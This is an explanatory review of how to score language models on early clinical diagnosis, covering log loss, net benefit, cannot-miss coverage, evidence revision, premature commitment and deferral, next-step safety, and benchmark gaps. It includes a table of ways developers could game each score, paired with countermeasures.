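The first model scores 0, the second −0.4 and the third about −10. A model that also asked about a symptom present in half of lung cancer patients and a tenth of other patients could lower the loss to about 24, giving a skill score of 0.08. The gain is small because one question can't provide much information about whether a patient has a rare disease.

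Real models don't always beat this reference. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in September 2026, with reasoning switched off or minimised, on 135 decisions from 62 cases. For each decision, the models chose between four actions, such as urgent care or asking for more information, and gave a probability for each action. Jev, a model designed to give probabilities, had the best Brier score, 0.610, and clearly beat a forecast that ignored the patient and always gave the actions' usual frequencies (0.730). But Jev's average log loss was slightly worse than that forecast's, at 1.371 against 1.347. Log loss punishes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so Jev probably made a few of them.

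Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases, because some cases are harder to predict than others. If one model has a lower loss on textbook emergencies than another has on vague coughs, that does not show that the first model is better.

### Why harm still needs a weight

Log loss scores all diseases the same way. A model that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.4% receives the same penalty whether the patient has a harmless condition or cancer.

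Log loss also averages over decisions that no doctor would face. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that log loss is equivalent to adding up the harm from a model's decisions over every possible trade-off between misses and false alarms, with extra weight on the extreme trade-offs. Accuracy is the special case that considers only one trade-off, in which the two errors are equally bad. They reviewed papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, and fewer than 5% of papers used log loss.

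The chest X-ray example shows how much the size of the harm matters. It used invented harm values of 100 units for a missed cancer, 20 for a cancer in a patient who gets an X-ray, and 1 for each X-ray. With those values, the doctor should order an X-ray when the chance of cancer is above 1.25%. In the last column, both cancer values are ten times larger, which lowers the threshold to 0.125%.

| Chance given to cancer | Log loss | Total harm, threshold 1.25% | Total harm, threshold 0.125% |
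|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 26 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 0.01% | 37 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 25% | 292 | 1,080 | 1,800 |

At the higher threshold, only the third model leads to X-rays, and it does the most harm. At the lower threshold, it ties for the least harm and the second model does the most. Log loss ranks the models the same way at both thresholds, so it can't replace a judgement about harm.

Medical statisticians already use a measure called net benefit for this purpose. At a threshold *t*, it equals

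(true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients

At a threshold of 1.25%, the third model has a net benefit of −0.0086, lower than the net benefit of zero from testing nobody. Doctors may disagree about the exact threshold, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range. For lung cancer in patients with a cough, that range might be 0.1% to 3%.

### Coverage of cannot-miss diagnoses

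For this measure, doctors list the dangerous diseases that a good clinician would keep in mind at each stage, before they see any model's answers. They weight each disease by its probability multiplied by the harm of missing it. Coverage is then

sum of the weights of the diseases the model kept open / sum of all the weights

Suppose the list for the man with the cough contains heart failure (1% × 50 = 0.5), lung cancer (0.4% × 100 = 0.4) and tuberculosis (0.2% × 50 = 0.1). A model that leaves out tuberculosis has 90% coverage, and one that leaves out lung cancer has 60%. These numbers are invented, and several doctors would need to agree on real weights.

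*ClinDEF* (2025) uses a simpler rule, scoring a differential out of ten. Full marks require at least three reasonable diagnoses, including highly lethal but treatable ones. A differential that misses the most dangerous diagnosis for a symptom, such as a brain bleed in someone with a headache, scores zero. This rule is easy to apply, but it encourages models to list the deadliest disease even when the facts make it extremely unlikely. Weighting diagnoses by probability reduces that incentive.

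### Useful questions and tests

A question or test is useful if it avoids more harm than it costs. The score is

(harm without the information − harm with it) / cost of getting it

If 40 of 10,000 patients with a cough have lung cancer, then under the first set of costs, X-raying everyone avoids 3,200 units of harm at a cost of 10,000, or 0.32 per unit of cost. Asking about the symptom first and X-raying only the 1,016 people who say yes avoids 1,600 units at a cost of 1,016, or about 1.6 per unit of cost, so only the second plan avoids more harm than it costs.

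This calculation does not penalize asking the question, just as Microsoft's diagnostic benchmark does not penalize questions within a visit. A test of a chatbot should apply a small penalty for each question, since patients may give up on a long interview. Prices for medical tests can come from hospital lists. *GraphDx* (2026) instead used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to estimate them, which is easier but adds another source of error.

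DDx-TRACE scores models without estimating harm. Physicians labelled each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary, and the benchmark measures the share of essential scans a model obtained. It also records when the model first gave the right diagnosis and when it had both the right diagnosis and all the essential scans. A long gap between the two suggests a lucky guess. Because the physicians worked from complete published cases, hindsight may have made some scans look more essential than they were at the time.

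To keep hindsight out of the scoring, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) counts a question as essential only if the facts available at that point justify it. A model that fails to ask an essential question gets at most 2 out of 5 for seeking information, however many other good questions it asks. The model still gets credit for asking if the patient can't answer.

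### Revision after a new fact

A finding's likelihood ratio determines how far the odds of a disease should move. We can compare that with how far the model moved them:

revision ratio = ln(odds after / odds before) / ln(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 1 is ideal. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model gave the fact too little weight, a ratio above 1 means it gave the fact too much, and a negative ratio means it moved its estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a clear chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 0.27, which should lower a 2% chance of lung cancer to about 0.55%. A model that lowers it only to 1% has a ratio of about 0.5, and one that lowers it to 0.1% has a ratio of about 2.3.

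Many findings have no reliable likelihood ratio. For those, a panel of doctors can judge how much each finding should change the probability of a diagnosis, as in script concordance tests.

The formula doesn't work for a fact that should change nothing, because ln 1 is zero. For such facts, the test should report the size of the shift itself. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran such a check using MedEVM, a benchmark that reveals 1,050 published cases one fact at a time. They tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and several versions of Qwen. At some point in each case, they inserted either a repeated fact or irrelevant text. Neither added evidence, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons. Changing the order of the early facts altered the final outcome 29.0–52.9% of the time.

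The same study added weakly or strongly misleading findings to some cases. The strongly misleading findings lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak ones. Part of that drop may be reasonable, since evidence for the wrong disease should make a good doctor less sure of the right one. A revision ratio would distinguish a justified shift in confidence from an excessive one.

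### Answering too soon, or too late

This measure consists of two rates. Premature commitment is how often the model commits to a diagnosis at stages with too few facts to support one. Needless deferral is how often it does not commit at stages with enough facts.

The results of You and colleagues show why a test should score both premature commitment and needless deferral. Of the 135 decisions, 37 called for more information and 98 did not. When Jev chose between four actions, it committed prematurely in 34 of the 37 (92%) and deferred needlessly in one of the 98. When Jev was asked separately whether the information was sufficient, premature commitment fell to one of the 37 (3%), but needless deferral rose to 54 of the 98 (55%). The model and the patients were the same, so either rate alone would have been misleading.

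Feng and colleagues also count both errors. In their tests, Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6%. Larger and newer models more often waited too long or never answered. Turning on reasoning raised the rate of early answers to 94–99.7% in the seven models they tested this on. When they held back early answers until the facts were sufficient, accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6–48.4 points. We would expect some gain because the models then had more facts, but its size shows how much answering early had lowered accuracy.

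MedEVM defines sufficient facts as those that leave only one of ten candidate diagnoses possible. It kept only the cases where three AI models agreed on when that happened. An undifferentiated case may never reach that point. A doctor can know enough to order an X-ray for a cough, or to wait two weeks, without knowing its cause. A test of early diagnosis should therefore count facts as sufficient when they are enough to make the next decision, even if they don't settle the diagnosis.

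### Is the next step safe?

Two recent benchmarks focus on what the patient or doctor should do next. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) provides the cases that You and colleagues used. A model responds to what a patient has disclosed so far, and GPT-5.5 classifies the response as asking for information or as recommending self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, or urgent care. Hua, Na and Ayubcha tested 11 models. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

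This is hard to judge. In one example from Hua and colleagues, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" In May 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care advice, a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, some common causes and, at the end, several questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step. The criticism is fair, but the warnings could save a life. The benchmark's reference answers are also open to debate, because their reviewers were a PhD candidate in public health and a medical trainee, not experienced doctors.

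*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores many possible actions in each of 100 cases, which are based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. At least three physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. Both recommending a bad action and omitting a necessary one count as harm, and severe errors count more than mild ones. In tests from May and June 2026, the 20 main language models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9–24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. However, the grading was strict and often treated an action as omitted if the model only implied it.

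Wu and colleagues also calculated the harm of doing nothing, which could have been severe in 37% of cases. An early-diagnosis test should make the same comparison:

relative harm = harm of the model's advice / harm of doing nothing

A value above 1 means the patient would have been better off without the advice. Doing nothing will be much harder to beat among ordinary patients with a cough, most of whom recover anyway.

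A test should score safety-netting separately. For the man with the cough, doctors might decide in advance that good advice must mention coughing up blood, weight loss and breathlessness, and say how soon to return if the cough persists. The score would be the share of these points that the advice includes. People without medical training should also read the advice and say what they would do, because patients may overlook something that a doctor would notice.

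### How models could game the scores

A developer can improve almost any one of these scores without making the model better. The test therefore needs to pair each score with a second one that gets worse when a developer does this.

| Score | How to game it | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Give every patient the base rate | Skill compared with the base rate |
| Cannot-miss coverage | List every dangerous disease | A length limit, and urgent tests recommended per 1,000 patients |
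| Essential tests obtained | Order every test | Cost, and the share of unnecessary tests |
| Harm avoided per unit of cost | Test only the most obvious cases | Total harm avoided |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected later | Change the diagnosis after every fact | Correct diagnoses abandoned, and shifts after irrelevant facts |
| Premature commitment | Always ask another question | Needless deferral |
| Emergencies sent to urgent care | Send everyone to hospital | Non-urgent patients sent to urgent care |
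| Safety-netting | Add the same forty warning signs to every answer | Whether readers can say what should bring them back |

The study by You and colleagues has a real example of the first row. The forecast that always gave the usual frequencies had a calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.133 to 0.317 for the five models, even though it gave no information about individual patients.

Models can also easily earn high scores for their written explanations, so the six measures exclude them. Braitsch and colleagues graded the models' written reasoning with a rubric designed for doctors. About 91% of the records reached the threshold for high-quality reasoning, although average accuracy across the models was only 56%.

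### What existing benchmarks cover

MedQA includes none of the six measures, and the newer benchmarks each include a few. In this table, "partly" usually means that a benchmark leaves out probabilities, costs or one of the paired errors.

| Benchmark | Probabilities | Cannot-miss coverage | Questions and tests | Revision | Commitment | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD Manual cases with PrIME-LLM | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
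| HealthBench | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Script concordance tests | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| SDBench, Nori and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| OncoRounds, Braitsch and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| *DDx-TRACE* | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| MedEVM, Feng and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
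| NOHARM, Wu and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Coverage of cannot-miss diagnoses is the biggest gap. Jiang and colleagues' rubric touches on all six measures, but it uses 1-to-5 ratings instead of probabilities and costs. Nobody has tested whether different raters would agree.

Running several of these benchmarks would only partly fill the gaps, because they use different patients, from people with leukaemia to people with a sore throat. A model's apparent strengths and weaknesses might just reflect which cases were easier. A better test would apply all six measures to the same patients.

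### One number or a profile?

There is a good case for a single score, because a clinic choosing between two models has to pick one, and a developer who can choose from a dozen measures will advertise the most flattering. If everyone agreed on how bad each error is, total expected harm would be the only result that mattered. Wu and colleagues come close to this with a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's recommendations that experts considered appropriate) with recall (the share of necessary actions that the model recommended).

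But people disagree about how bad each error is, and the severity also depends on where the model will be used. In the cough example, treating a missed cancer as ten times worse moved the third model from last place to joint first. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. Among the five models that You and colleagues tested, Jev came fourth at choosing the right action but had the best Brier score. A single score can also hide a serious weakness when a model does well elsewhere, and PrIME-LLM's small penalty for uneven performance does little to prevent that.

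A profile that reports each score separately is therefore the better main result. A clinic can apply its own weights to a profile, which it can't do if the test publishes only a total. DDx-TRACE reports separate scores for similar reasons. Jiang and colleagues make the profile the main result and allow an optional total. They also include a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which good scores elsewhere can't cancel. If a test does publish a total, its designers should fix the weights before they see any results.

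### Do the scores predict outcomes in care?

The scores are useful only if models that do well on them also lead to better care. A first study could run several models alongside normal visits without showing their answers to doctors or patients. Researchers would follow the patients and check whether each model's profile, measured earlier on other cases, predicted how many serious diseases it missed and how many needless tests it recommended. They should also check how well each model's MedQA score predicted these results, because a new measure that predicts no better than an exam isn't worth the extra cost.

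Comparing whole models won't be enough because there are too few of them. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between a score and an outcome would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Researchers should also compare cases within each model, for example to see whether it misses more disease among patients for whom it answered prematurely. Feng and colleagues found that such measures helped predict wrong diagnoses in their benchmark, even after accounting for the model's confidence, but they did not study outcomes in patient care.

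The second step is a randomised trial in which some clinics use a model with a strong profile and others use one with a weaker profile that is still safe enough for patients. Deaths and missed cancers are rare, so the trial would also need to measure more common outcomes, such as unplanned visits within 14 days. Detecting a drop in such visits from 5% to 4% of patients would take about 6,700 patients in each group, and more if the trial randomises whole clinics rather than individual patients.

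In the randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans for the benchmark's cases with help from GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, although they often left out good suggestions from the model. The plans were for written cases, so the study can't show whether patients would have been healthier.
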